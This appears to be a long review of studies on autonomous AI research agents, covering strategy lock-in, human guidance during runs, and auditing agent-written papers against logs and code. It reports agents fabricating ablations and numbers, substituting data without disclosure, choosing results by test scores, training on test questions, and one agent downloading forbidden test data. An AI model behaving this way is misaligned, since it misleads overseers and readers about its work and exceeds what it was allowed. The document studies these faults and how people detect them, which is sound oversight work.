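The distinction lets them split the shortfall of a run into two parts. Let V be the score of an agent that stayed with strategy s, V\*(s) the best score that s could reach with perfect execution, and V\* the best score of any strategy. Then

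V\* − V = [V\* − V\*(s)] + [V\*(s) − V].

Suppose supervised fine-tuning could reach 60% on some test, reinforcement learning could reach 75%, and an agent using supervised fine-tuning has 55%. Of the 20 missing points, 15 are due to the strategy and five to its execution, so further tuning can recover at most five. (These numbers are invented. Nobody knows V\* in a real run, so the formula clarifies the problem but doesn't measure it.)

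### How rarely agents change strategy

The evidence for lock-in comes from 1,338 recorded runs of *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives an agent a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to improve the model's score on a test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions of the same models. The rules, summarised on Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, forbid human interaction and any predefined strategy, so the agents in these runs worked without human guidance.

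Only 900 of the runs started any training. They contain 5,111 training experiments, an average of 5.7 per run. Lim and colleagues labelled each experiment's strategy and compared it with that of the next experiment. Of 3,557 adjacent pairs, 74 (2.1%) changed strategy. The algorithm changed in 35 of these, the data source in 38 and the stages in one.

The strategy tried first depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began with supervised fine-tuning of the whole model in 71.9% of its runs. OpenAI's Codex CLI began with a form that uses less compute and trains only a small add-on in 89.5% of its runs. The difference was in the same direction in all 28 combinations of benchmark and base model.

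The true rate of change is probably somewhat above 2.1%, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source in only 1,801 of 4,344 labelled experiments. It's also unclear what the rate should be, because an agent with time for five or six experiments may be right to stay with one strategy, and the study has no human researchers for comparison.

Switching didn't always help, either. The 35 changes of algorithm occurred in just 16 runs, and 15 of the changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning. Lim and colleagues describe five of the 16 runs in detail. In the clearest success, a model's win rate in a writing test rose from about 8% to 16.7% after the agent switched to training on pairs of better and worse answers. Three others improved slightly, one of them by a single exam problem, and one got worse. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists both rigid and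 excessively volatile research directions as common failures. In the volatile cases, agents abandon an idea after a few failed experiments without finding out why they failed.

### Advice the agent took and advice it ignored

Perhaps the agents kept their strategy because they couldn't tell it was failing. To test this, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Code (running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model) a journal of its experiments, a library of practical training advice, and a separate evaluator agent that diagnosed each trained model and suggested what to do next. The agent trained one small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and AIME 2025 (30 problems from a difficult US mathematics competition).

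The resources raised the average score from 33.3% to 48.6%, over three runs per test. The agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in seven of nine reports, and in one of them it told the agent to abandon supervised fine-tuning. The agent wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and trained 14 variants with supervised fine-tuning instead.

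Each test was run only once and the evaluator kept repeating the same few recommendations, so the 21 refusals probably represent a handful of independent decisions and are weaker evidence than they look. On GSM8K, the agent did move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning because its original plan included that step, so it could evidently carry out a change of strategy that was already planned.

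A ten-week case study suggests one reason for this behaviour. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an image-recognition model through about a hundred experiments. Their workflow kept a change only if it beat the best result so far. This rule favours small improvements to a well-tuned design, because a new approach often starts out worse. In the invented example above, a first attempt at reinforcement learning might score 50%, and the agent would discard it in favour of the 55% it already had, although reinforcement learning could eventually have reached 75%.

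### Reviewing the plan before training

Lim and colleagues tested early human review on AIME 2025. The agent kept its journal, library and evaluator, but a person had to approve its plan before it could start.

The agent first proposed supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 to 30,000 examples, with two or three passes through the data. The reviewer sent the plan back, arguing that too much fine-tuning can damage a model's reasoning and that it should serve only to teach the answer format. In its second plan, the agent cut fine-tuning to one pass through at most 3,000 examples and gave most of the budget to reinforcement learning. The reviewer approved this and asked the agent to match the format of the test. From then on the agent worked alone. It found that the base model could already produce the required format, so it skipped supervised fine-tuning.

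The review changed the plan, and the agent went further in the new direction than the reviewer had asked. But the run reached its best result within the first few rounds of training. The agent then adjusted the learning rate and one other setting back and forth, and most of the later models scored zero. It did not go back to its best model or reconsider reinforcement learning.

When the model had eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, the best guided run solved four and the plain agent solved one. Lim and colleagues regard this difference as within normal variation and rely more on the record of what the agent did.

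That record also shows that the same agent could choose reinforcement learning without a reviewer. In a representative unguided run on AIME 2025, it used only reinforcement learning, and the evaluator suggested three times that it add supervised fine-tuning. The human reviewer had advised nearly the opposite. So the review changed one plan, but the evidence doesn't show that the agent would otherwise have missed the strategy, or that the reviewer's choice was better.

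### One instruction in the middle

For the second intervention, Lim and colleagues branched an existing run on each of the three tests:

1. They chose a point partway through the run, after the agent had settled on a strategy, and took the model it had trained so far.
2. From that point, one branch continued without guidance.
3. In another branch, the agent received a single instruction to switch to a strategy that the researchers named. It had the same remaining budget and no further help.

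The instructed branch ended with higher scores on all three tests. The largest gain, 17.44 points, almost certainly came from GSM8K, because it equals 230 of that test's 1,319 problems and doesn't match a whole number of problems on either of the other tests.

They also asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative, and it carried on as before. This makes it unlikely that the interruption alone caused the improvement. Together with the evaluator's advice, it also helps show which features of the instruction mattered.

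| Input during the run | Named another strategy | Binding | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's advice | Yes | No | Rejected all 21 suggestions |
| Request to reconsider | No | No | Kept its strategy |
| Instruction to switch | Yes | Yes | Switched, and scored higher on all three tests |

Lim and colleagues conclude that agents lack "the decision to reopen a committed strategy". But the request to reconsider invited that decision and had no effect. The successful instruction both ordered the agent to change strategy and told it which one to use. Ordering the agent to change strategy but letting it choose the new one would help to separate these two features.

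Late in the project, Safdar and Saadeldin required bold ideas from their agent and listed five examples. The agent then tried adaptations of all five. A reviewer who names an alternative therefore has a lot of influence over what the agent explores, and a poor suggestion could waste the rest of the budget.

### How far to trust the comparison

The three wins come from one branched run per test, and with only three pairs even a clean sweep gives a p-value of 0.25.

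The choice of runs matters too. This table compares the instructed branches with the average scores of agents that had no human guidance.

| Test | Plain agent, average | Agent with journal, library and evaluator, average | Branch with instruction to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.70% | 77.30% | 65.20% |
| HumanEval | 32.00% | 62.80% | 62.80% |

The instructed branch only matched the better-equipped agent's average on HumanEval and fell 12 points short of it on GSM8K. The uninstructed GSM8K branch scored about 47.8% (the instructed score minus the 17.44-point gain), well below both averages. The instruction seems to have usefully improved a poor run, but it didn't raise the agent's score above what it often achieved alone.

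A poor run is also likely to score higher on a second attempt, regardless of what the agent is told. The plain agent's GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 13.6. Two branches of the same run should differ less because they share their early history. Researchers could measure how much less by running several continuations from the same point without instructions.

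Lim and colleagues also had the run's record when they chose the branch point and the alternative strategy. If that record included the end of the original run, their instruction benefited from hindsight, as some of the scripted comments in AutoResearchClaw may have. A supervisor of a live run has to decide without knowing whether the agent is about to recover.

All of these experiments used one base model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and an agent that is no longer among the best. Lim and colleagues tried newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but left them out because their results varied widely or they trained on the test questions. Fable 5's best HumanEval run reached 54.3%, far above the plain Opus 4.6 average, but in one AIME run it spent about 72% of its time investigating slow training. Newer agents may therefore need help with different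 problems, and the study can't show whether they would respond to the same instruction.

The review before training covered only AIME 2025 and applied to a fresh run with a full ten-hour budget, while the mid-run instruction covered three tests and applied to partly trained models with less time left. A fair comparison would randomly assign fresh runs to early review, a mid-run instruction, both or neither, and set in advance when the instruction comes and what the reviewer may see. With a standard deviation of 9.6 points, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference on GSM8K would require about 15 runs per group. Those 60 runs would use 2,400 processor-hours, at four processors for ten hours each.

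### RSI-Master's one extra problem

A second test of mid-run guidance is even smaller. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training system in which worker agents run experiments, reviewer agents check the evidence, and a main agent decides what to try next. In an unguided run on AIME 2025, the best score reached 23.33% and stayed there until the 12-hour limit. Du and colleagues then continued the run from its sixth experiment with guidance from a human expert who had studied the results so far. Within 1.65 hours, the score rose to 26.67%.

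AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the score rose from seven correct answers to eight. If a model has a 23% chance of solving each problem, its score varies by more than two problems from one attempt to the next through luck. The reported figure is also the best score so far, which can only go up, and each new model is another chance to get a lucky result. The original run never reached eight correct answers in its remaining hours, which counts slightly in the guidance's favour. Du and colleagues say this shows that human intervention "can accelerate" the research, but one problem in one run is very little evidence. They also don't describe the expert's advice, so readers can't tell whether it changed the strategy or only its execution.

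The evidence is better for the automatic reviewers in RSI-Master. Removing them lowered the average score over seven tests from 54.49 to 44.67, although two of the tests account for about two-thirds of the drop. Du and colleagues found eleven times when a reviewer's report changed the main agent's next action, seven in the first fifth of the run and two in the last fifth.

This contrasts with the evaluator whose 21 strategy suggestions had no effect. One possible reason is that RSI-Master's main agent chooses directions but runs no experiments itself, so it has no half-finished training run to protect. However, the two systems differ in many other ways, and neither study tested this explanation.

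### Does the decision need a person?

Agents may revise their strategies more readily when the software makes them choose their next step after every round. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a controller called BRED that does this. After each round, a language model reads the best solution so far and a log of earlier results, then chooses whether to start a new line of work, extend the best solution, refine it or stop.

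On a forecasting task, BRED tried three established designs in its first three rounds, and none beat the starting model. In the fourth round, the language model reviewed the failures and, without a person telling it to, switched to a different goal: using relationships between the variables in the data. That round produced the first improvement, lowering the average error from 0.4382 to 0.4226, and later rounds lowered it to 0.4172.

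The controller did better when it had more of the history. The error was 0.4172 with the full log, 0.4244 with only the last round and 0.4299 with no history. Part of this gain doesn't come from better decisions, because the version without history also had to restart from the original model every time and couldn't build on its own successes. If three extensions in a row bring no progress and the model selects a fourth, the software makes it start a new line of work instead.

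*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) offers another automatic remedy. Its eight agents, working independently on the same research problem, settled into five different "idea basins" and stayed there. On 13 long tasks, the remedy outperformed both a single run and the best of several independent runs with the same total computing budget. A human supervisor should have to outperform such methods, not just an unsupervised agent.

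Trying more strategies isn't enough by itself to produce better results. Agents using the structured post-training tools from *AutoTrainess* (2026) explored a broader range of training methods mid-run. Yet in Du and colleagues' comparison on *PostTrainBench*, AutoTrainess averaged 30.75 and Claude Code averaged 43.68, with both using the same language model.

### When results should change the plan

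A person who reviews a run partway through can use the first results while there is still time to act on them. A reviewer who sees only the plan has to guess which strategy will stall, and one who sees only the finished model may recognise the mistake after the budget is spent. On GSM8K, the better-equipped agent made about 90% of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, which limits how much text the language model can process. The second half added only 2.1 points, so trying another strategy then would have risked little.

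*MLE Agents* (2026) describes engineers steering an agent, without pausing it, as it improves recommendation software. After the agent failed eight times in a row to tune the optimizer (the part of the training program that updates the model), the engineers told it to search for new model designs instead. *MatHarness* (2026), on materials science, separates technical corrections, which the system can save and reuse, from decisions about goals and when to stop, which a person still makes in every study. Neither study has a control group, so they show that mid-run steering is practical but not how much it helps.

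It is hard to know when to step in. Liu and colleagues designed AutoResearchClaw to pause when the agent is uncertain, but this would help only if an agent stuck in a bad strategy registers as uncertain. A simpler option is to write the decision into the plan. For example, a reviewer could require in advance that the agent spend two hours on reinforcement learning if three rounds of supervised fine-tuning together add less than one point. This resembles the decision rules that Vaccaro recommends registering for studies that proceed in steps. The GSM8K run suggests that an agent will follow a planned switch, although Lim and colleagues didn't test one that depends on results.

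A rule set in advance also limits the bias that comes from reacting to results. If the aim is to produce a good model, the agent can change strategy freely, provided that the final score comes from questions it never used to choose a strategy. If the aim is to show that reinforcement learning works better than supervised fine-tuning, switching strategy because of disappointing scores makes the comparison unfair, and the researchers need to run both methods again. If people change the measure of success, scores from before and after the change aren't comparable until someone re-evaluates the earlier models with the new measure. This is true even when the change is justified, as it was in *MLE Agents*, where the engineers discovered that their score rewarded trivially easy predictions.

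## Checking claims afterwards: final papers, logs and code

An agent can change strategy freely if its final score comes from questions it never used to choose one. A finished paper rarely shows whether the agent followed that rule. A reviewer who checks the work afterwards may also have the code and the trace logs, which record what the agent did and decided during a run, including results it left out of the paper. How much she can detect depends heavily on which of these she has.

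In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured this difference. They first looked for four faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, then tested whether a language model could detect the same faults in the systems' work.

### Four faults in an invented task

Luo and colleagues made up a new task because any well-known dataset may be in a language model's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

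Luo and colleagues tested how automated research systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers score a method. They asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets, which fell into five tiers of difficulty. Random names hid the difficulty, but the researchers showed the best earlier score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy datasets when it could see the earlier scores, with the easiest tier making up 47.1% of its selections, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't see them.

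Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest leakage. They ran each system 20 times and found none. The AI Scientist v2 did report scores of 97% to 100% in four runs, but this was because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither paper disclosed them.

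Metric misuse is reporting whichever measure of success looks best. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid accuracy scores, one weighted towards items with many different shapes and the other towards items with many colours. They then mislabelled some test items to make one score look worse. The systems' choices depended more on which score the instructions listed first than on the results. When the shape score came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both scores with other measures in 16 of its 40 runs.

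The clearest problem was selective reporting. Both systems rate their own attempts and continue with the best one, and the component that rates them has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Researchers use validation data to compare versions during development and test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues then reversed only the test scores, so the attempt that ranked best on training and validation data now had the worst test score.

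| Attempt selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 selections from 20 projects. If the systems had ignored the test scores, reversing them would not have changed the selections. The reversed scores are artificial, since an attempt that does badly on validation data rarely does very well on the test. The experiment therefore shows that test scores influence the selection, but not how much this inflates the results in real papers.

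### Why selective reporting doesn't show

Suppose the agent in the spam study trains five versions of its filter, all with a true accuracy of 90%. It tests each version on a separate random sample of 900 emails, so each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900), or one percentage point. The scores are 89.2%, 90.5%, 89.8%, 91.4% and 90.1%. The agent writes a paper about the fourth version and reports 91.4%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary filter.

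The improvement in that paper is luck, although every number in it is true. The 91.4% is in the logs under the right version, and rerunning the code on the same emails will reproduce it. But even though no version is really better than 90%, the best of five such scores is 91.2% on average, and the best of 20 is 91.9%. An agent that trained only one version and happened to score 91.4% could have written the same paper, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how many versions were trained.

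The agent could have avoided the problem by using validation data to choose one version and testing only that one. That version's expected test score would then be 90%, however many versions the agent had tried.

Omissions also seem to be hard for AI reviewers to find in human-written papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

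*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of the 11 people asked had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or otherwise make them look better. The researchers had read the model's raw outputs and all the code, so they didn't have to rely on the papers' accounts.

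### What an AI auditor could detect

For the detection test, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, 100 with the fault and 100 without. The auditor was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It judged the projects once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code. Both times, it was given written rules on what to look for.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Faults caught | False alarms | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught | False alarms |
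|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did hardly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time because half the projects had the fault. Logs and code raised its accuracy for every fault. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements, but Fisher's exact test on the published accuracies gives about 0.002 for benchmark choice and 0.001 for selective reporting. Even at those values, chance is an unlikely explanation.

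The way the researchers created some of the faults may exaggerate the gap. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. If the paper stayed the same, it contained no evidence of the fault, and no auditor reading only the paper could have done better than chance. Real leakage might leave a suspiciously high score in the paper. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so we can't tell from the published results how much each contributed.

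This auditor's flags would often be wrong. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular fault, the auditor would flag about 78 of them using logs and code. It would also flag 270 of the 900 others, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. The flags could still help a human reviewer decide where to look first.

Newer models do much better on a somewhat easier task. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) falsified 25 of 50 claims from the final report of an automated study and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it found with the share of flagged claims that were false, was 0.965 with the full research record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the model must have missed most of the false claims. The task is easier because each false claim contradicts something in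 the record, whereas Luo and colleagues' auditor sometimes had to judge whether a choice was appropriate.

A good AI reviewer catches most errors of some other kinds in a manuscript. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewers on real papers with planted errors in citations, numbers and mathematics. The best systems found about 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Such errors often contradict another part of the paper or known facts, whereas a leaked test set or a missing run may not.

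### Ablations that nobody ran

An invented experiment can be as hard to spot as a missing one. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes up the result. During development, when an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablations, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score improved. Miyai and colleagues warn that reviewers "have no reliable means to detect" this from the text. A human author would have to check the result files.

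This is a particular danger for post-experiment guidance, because a request for more ablations is a normal comment on a draft. If the agent can't run new experiments at that stage, such a request may make the paper less faithful to its data. The comments in this case came from an AI reviewer, but a person's could have the same effect.

Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent results and gave it a clearly structured summary of the real ones. The summary was particularly important, but the agent still invented experiments. The researchers checked three finished papers against the code and results and found that at least two described extra experiments that were never run. The invented experiments were in side analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

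Higher review scores didn't mean fewer false claims either. For one of the three source papers, the researchers selected a follow-up that an AI reviewer had scored 6 out of 10. Other follow-ups, scored 6.25 and 6.50, contained more false numbers and claims.

### AutoResearchClaw's registry of measured values

Software can take over the most tedious part of late review, which is comparing the numbers in a paper with the measurements. AutoResearchClaw's number check does this with a registry of measured values:

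1. The experiment program reports its measurements through a separate module that it can't modify, so it can't change how the software measures success.
2. The software records the average, the standard deviation and the individual repetitions for each experimental condition.
3. Before the agent writes the draft, the software builds tables from the registry and adds them to the agent's instructions. The agent can read the registry but can't edit it.
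4. After the draft is finished, the software extracts its numerical claims and looks for each one among the values for the relevant condition.
5. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the software rejects the paper. Elsewhere, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

Liu and colleagues tested the registry by switching it off, again keeping the best of three unguided papers per topic. Acceptances rose from three of ten to five of ten, but a manual check found that three of the five accepted papers reported values no experiment had measured. That left two accepted papers without invented values, compared with three when the registry was on.

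The rise from three acceptances to five could easily be chance (p = 0.65). The evidence that the registry prevents invented numbers is stronger. Liu and colleagues also tested four versions of the pipeline that lacked other components but kept the registry. These versions and the complete system produced 39 finished papers, and the manual check found no invented values in any of them. Without the registry, at least three of ten papers contained invented values. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.007, although the papers share the same ten topics and so are not fully independent.

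Keeping only the highest-scoring of three papers may have made invented results look more common than they are in a typical run. If invented results make a paper look stronger, papers that contain them will tend to score higher.

### What a number check misses

A simpler check, which only tests whether a number appears anywhere in the agent's files, is nearly useless. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that it accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support. When they altered numbers slightly, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

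They built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number with the labels on the stored result. It certified 85 of their hand-labelled claims, and 78 of those were correct. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also supported, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the claim, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the supported numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven.

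AutoResearchClaw's registry falls between these two because it matches numbers by condition. Liu and colleagues didn't test it on each kind of fault separately, so the middle column of this table is inferred from their description of how it works.

| Fault in the paper | Would the registry catch it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented accuracy in the results | Yes | The registry itself |
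| A real accuracy from another condition | Usually | The registry itself |
| The best repetition presented as the average | Probably not, because both values are on the list | Comparing the sentence with the registry entry |
| The best of five versions, with the others left out | No | A full list of runs |
| An invented ablation described only in words | No | The logs |
| "Significantly better" when nobody ran a test | No | The analysis code and its output |
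| A claim about all text, based on one collection of emails | No | Judgement about how far the result applies |
| A measured gain from an invalid method | No | An expert who reads the code |

A person or another program could check most of the middle rows against the logs. The last two rows need judgement. Deciding whether accurate numbers answer the question also needs judgement, because the all-zero results on topic T10 passed the check too.

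Miyai and colleagues describe a performance gain that came from an invalid method. Their system's task was to improve a program that separates images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The standard test program processes the two kinds in separate batches. The system added a step that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch, so the score partly depended on which kind of batch the image was in. Measured performance rose, but the gain would probably disappear if the batches were mixed.

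Miyai and colleagues say human experts can recognise this mistake immediately. The agent introduced it while trying to improve the code, so someone reviewing the finished work can find it in the experiment if they read more than the paper.

### How many errors people find

Queen and colleagues also tested human reviewers. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in the same agent-written paper, which was about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The paper contained 36 planted errors that misrepresented the code or logs. The team had already discarded errors that were too obvious or almost impossible to find in an hour.

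Four randomly chosen participants had the paper and the code but weren't allowed to use AI tools. The other four also had the saved records of the run and an audit agent, a language model that searches the records and answers questions about them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
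| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The reviewers without the audit agent found less than 1% of the planted errors on average, and those with it found about 10%. Findings that didn't match a planted error may still have been correct, because an agent-written paper can also have errors nobody planted.

Eight people are too few for a precise estimate. With four in each group, the lowest p-value a rank-based test can give is 0.03, when everyone in one group does better than everyone in the other. The second group also had both the records and the AI help, so the study can't show how well people would do with the logs but no audit agent, which is probably the closest human equivalent of Luo and colleagues' test.

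Human reviewers also miss most errors planted in ordinary manuscripts. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of these errors, and training helped little. The rates in Queen and colleagues' study were much lower, possibly because the errors were of a different kind, and participants had to compare the paper with a large body of code to find them.

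When a fault is found late, part of the study can sometimes still be kept. In the same protein project, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data despite an instruction to avoid it. An audit agent traced some of the system's predictions to that download and identified the round in which it happened. DiscoveryAgent saves its complete state as it works, so the team could return to the end of round 5, block access to the data and rerun the later rounds.

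## Live researchers: Agent Laboratory, Agents4Science and logged interventions

The DiscoveryAgent team could repair its study because it could restart from an earlier round. *Agent Laboratory* describes a pipeline from January 2025 that gives people a similar option after every stage. Its evaluation is also one of the few in which researchers guided their own studies, whereas AutoResearchClaw's guidance came from a script.

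### Review after every stage

Agent Laboratory starts from a person's research idea and works through seven stages: literature review, plan, data preparation, experiments, interpretation, report and revision. In autonomous mode, the person supplies the idea and doesn't intervene again. In co-pilot mode, the system stops after each stage, and the person either lets it continue or has the agents repeat the stage with notes, such as a paper they missed or a technique they left out. Three of the seven reviews come before any results and four come after.

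The review right after the experiments could catch failures like the all-zero results on topic T10. Agent Laboratory's experiments sometimes gave 0% accuracy for every method, and the agents ran out of steps without fixing the problem. A person who noticed the zeros could order another attempt cheaply, because the experiment stage took about 35 minutes and cost about a dollar with o1-mini, the OpenAI model used for most of the work in the co-pilot test.

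In the co-pilot test, each researcher guided two studies, one on a topic of their choice and one on a topic from a list of five, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. The researchers then rated their own papers, and outside reviewers rated them too. The description of the test doesn't include the number of researchers, but there were probably four, with eight papers between them, because the averages for each kind of topic are all multiples of 0.25 and 75% of the participants answered an optional question.

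The table compares these ratings with those of papers that Agent Laboratory wrote autonomously. The overall score is out of 10 and the others are out of 4.

| Criterion | Autonomous, average of three models | Autonomous, o1-mini | Co-pilot, researchers' own ratings | Co-pilot, outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.13 | 2.75 |
| Significance | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
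| Clarity | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.88 | 2.63 |
| Soundness | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.25 | 2.38 |
| Presentation | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Contribution | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Overall | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.13 | 4.38 |

Outside reviewers scored the guided papers 0.58 points higher overall than the autonomous papers. *Agent Laboratory* measures the gains against the three-model average, but o1-mini alone is a fairer baseline because the guided papers used it. With that baseline, the overall gain stays the same, but the gain in quality shrinks from 0.75 to 0.45 points and the gain in soundness grows from 0.48 to 0.68.

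With so few papers, these gains could easily be chance. If individual overall scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between eight scores for the guided papers and about ten for o1-mini's autonomous papers has a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/10), or 0.47 points. Detecting a 0.58-point gain 80% of the time would take nearly 50 scores in each group. The January preprint said human feedback "significantly improves" the research, but the version of *Agent Laboratory* published in November 2025 drops the word "significantly". Even the guided papers scored about a point and a half below the average accepted paper at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

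### The ratings that fell

The guided papers scored lower than o1-mini's autonomous ones on three other ratings, all out of 5. Experiment quality fell from 3.2 to 2.38, usefulness from 4.3 to 3.75, and report quality from 3.2 to 3.13. Based on participants' feedback, *Agent Laboratory* attributes the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out a researcher's exact plan.

But different people gave the two sets of ratings. The researchers rated the papers they had guided, while ten volunteer PhD students rated the autonomous papers, reading three each. A researcher who had a particular experiment in mind will notice if the agents ran a different one, which a volunteer can't tell from the finished paper alone. The researchers also seem to have been harsher judges, since they gave their own papers 2.13 for quality and the outside reviewers gave the same papers 2.75. The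 outside reviewers didn't rate experiment quality separately, so we can't tell whether guidance made the experiments worse.

The test is also weak evidence about timing, because the researchers could comment after every stage. Outside ratings of soundness, clarity and presentation improved, while ratings of significance and contribution hardly changed. *Agent Laboratory* suggests that people concentrated on making the papers more presentable, which would point to late guidance. But a better plan could also raise soundness. A record of which stages the researchers repeated, and what they asked for in their notes, would be much better evidence than the scores.

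*Agent Laboratory* also gives a reason to distrust scores from language models. AI reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.8 from the volunteers. They even ranked the three underlying models in the opposite order. This matters for AutoResearchClaw, whose main scores probably came from a language model and whose threshold for acceptance was 5. Agent Laboratory's average autonomous paper would pass that threshold with the AI reviewers and fail it with the human ones. (Both the writing models and the reviewing models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.)

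### Who did the work at Agents4Science

A larger sample comes from Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 at which AI systems were the main authors and people could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes its 253 complete submissions. Authors had to disclose how much of the work AI did at four stages: the hypothesis, the experimental design and implementation, the analysis, and the writing. For each stage, they chose one of four categories, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

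In 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers, the authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at all four stages. Bianchi and colleagues say this gap suggests that better work tended to involve people more.

The fall depends on very few papers. A share of 14.9% fits seven of 47 papers (the conference accepted 48, so one may have lacked a full disclosure), and about 11 would have matched the share among submissions. Fisher's exact test comparing accepted with rejected papers gives p = 0.18. A broader measure, the share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage, barely differed between submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

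Acceptance is also a rough measure of quality. Three language models scored every submission from 1 to 6, and a human expert reviewed only the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. Among these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 and GPT-5 gave 2.30. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the positive results.

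### Why the disclosures can't show what guidance does

Even a large and certain difference in acceptance wouldn't show that human involvement caused it, because the authors decided how involved to be. The invented example below has 100 careful teams and 100 hurried ones. Careful teams are more likely to guide the AI, but guiding it doesn't change a team's chance of acceptance, which is 30% for careful teams and 10% for hurried ones.

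| Teams | With guidance | Accepted | Without guidance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Hurried | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 26 | 100 | 14 |

The guided papers do nearly twice as well here even though guidance has no effect. The disclosures are also the authors' own estimates, and two teams may mean different things by "95% AI".

People did more of the work on hypotheses and designs, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. This shows where researchers chose to spend their effort, but not where it helped most. A team that works hard on the hypothesis may also check the draft carefully, so improvements from late corrections could be wrongly attributed to early involvement.

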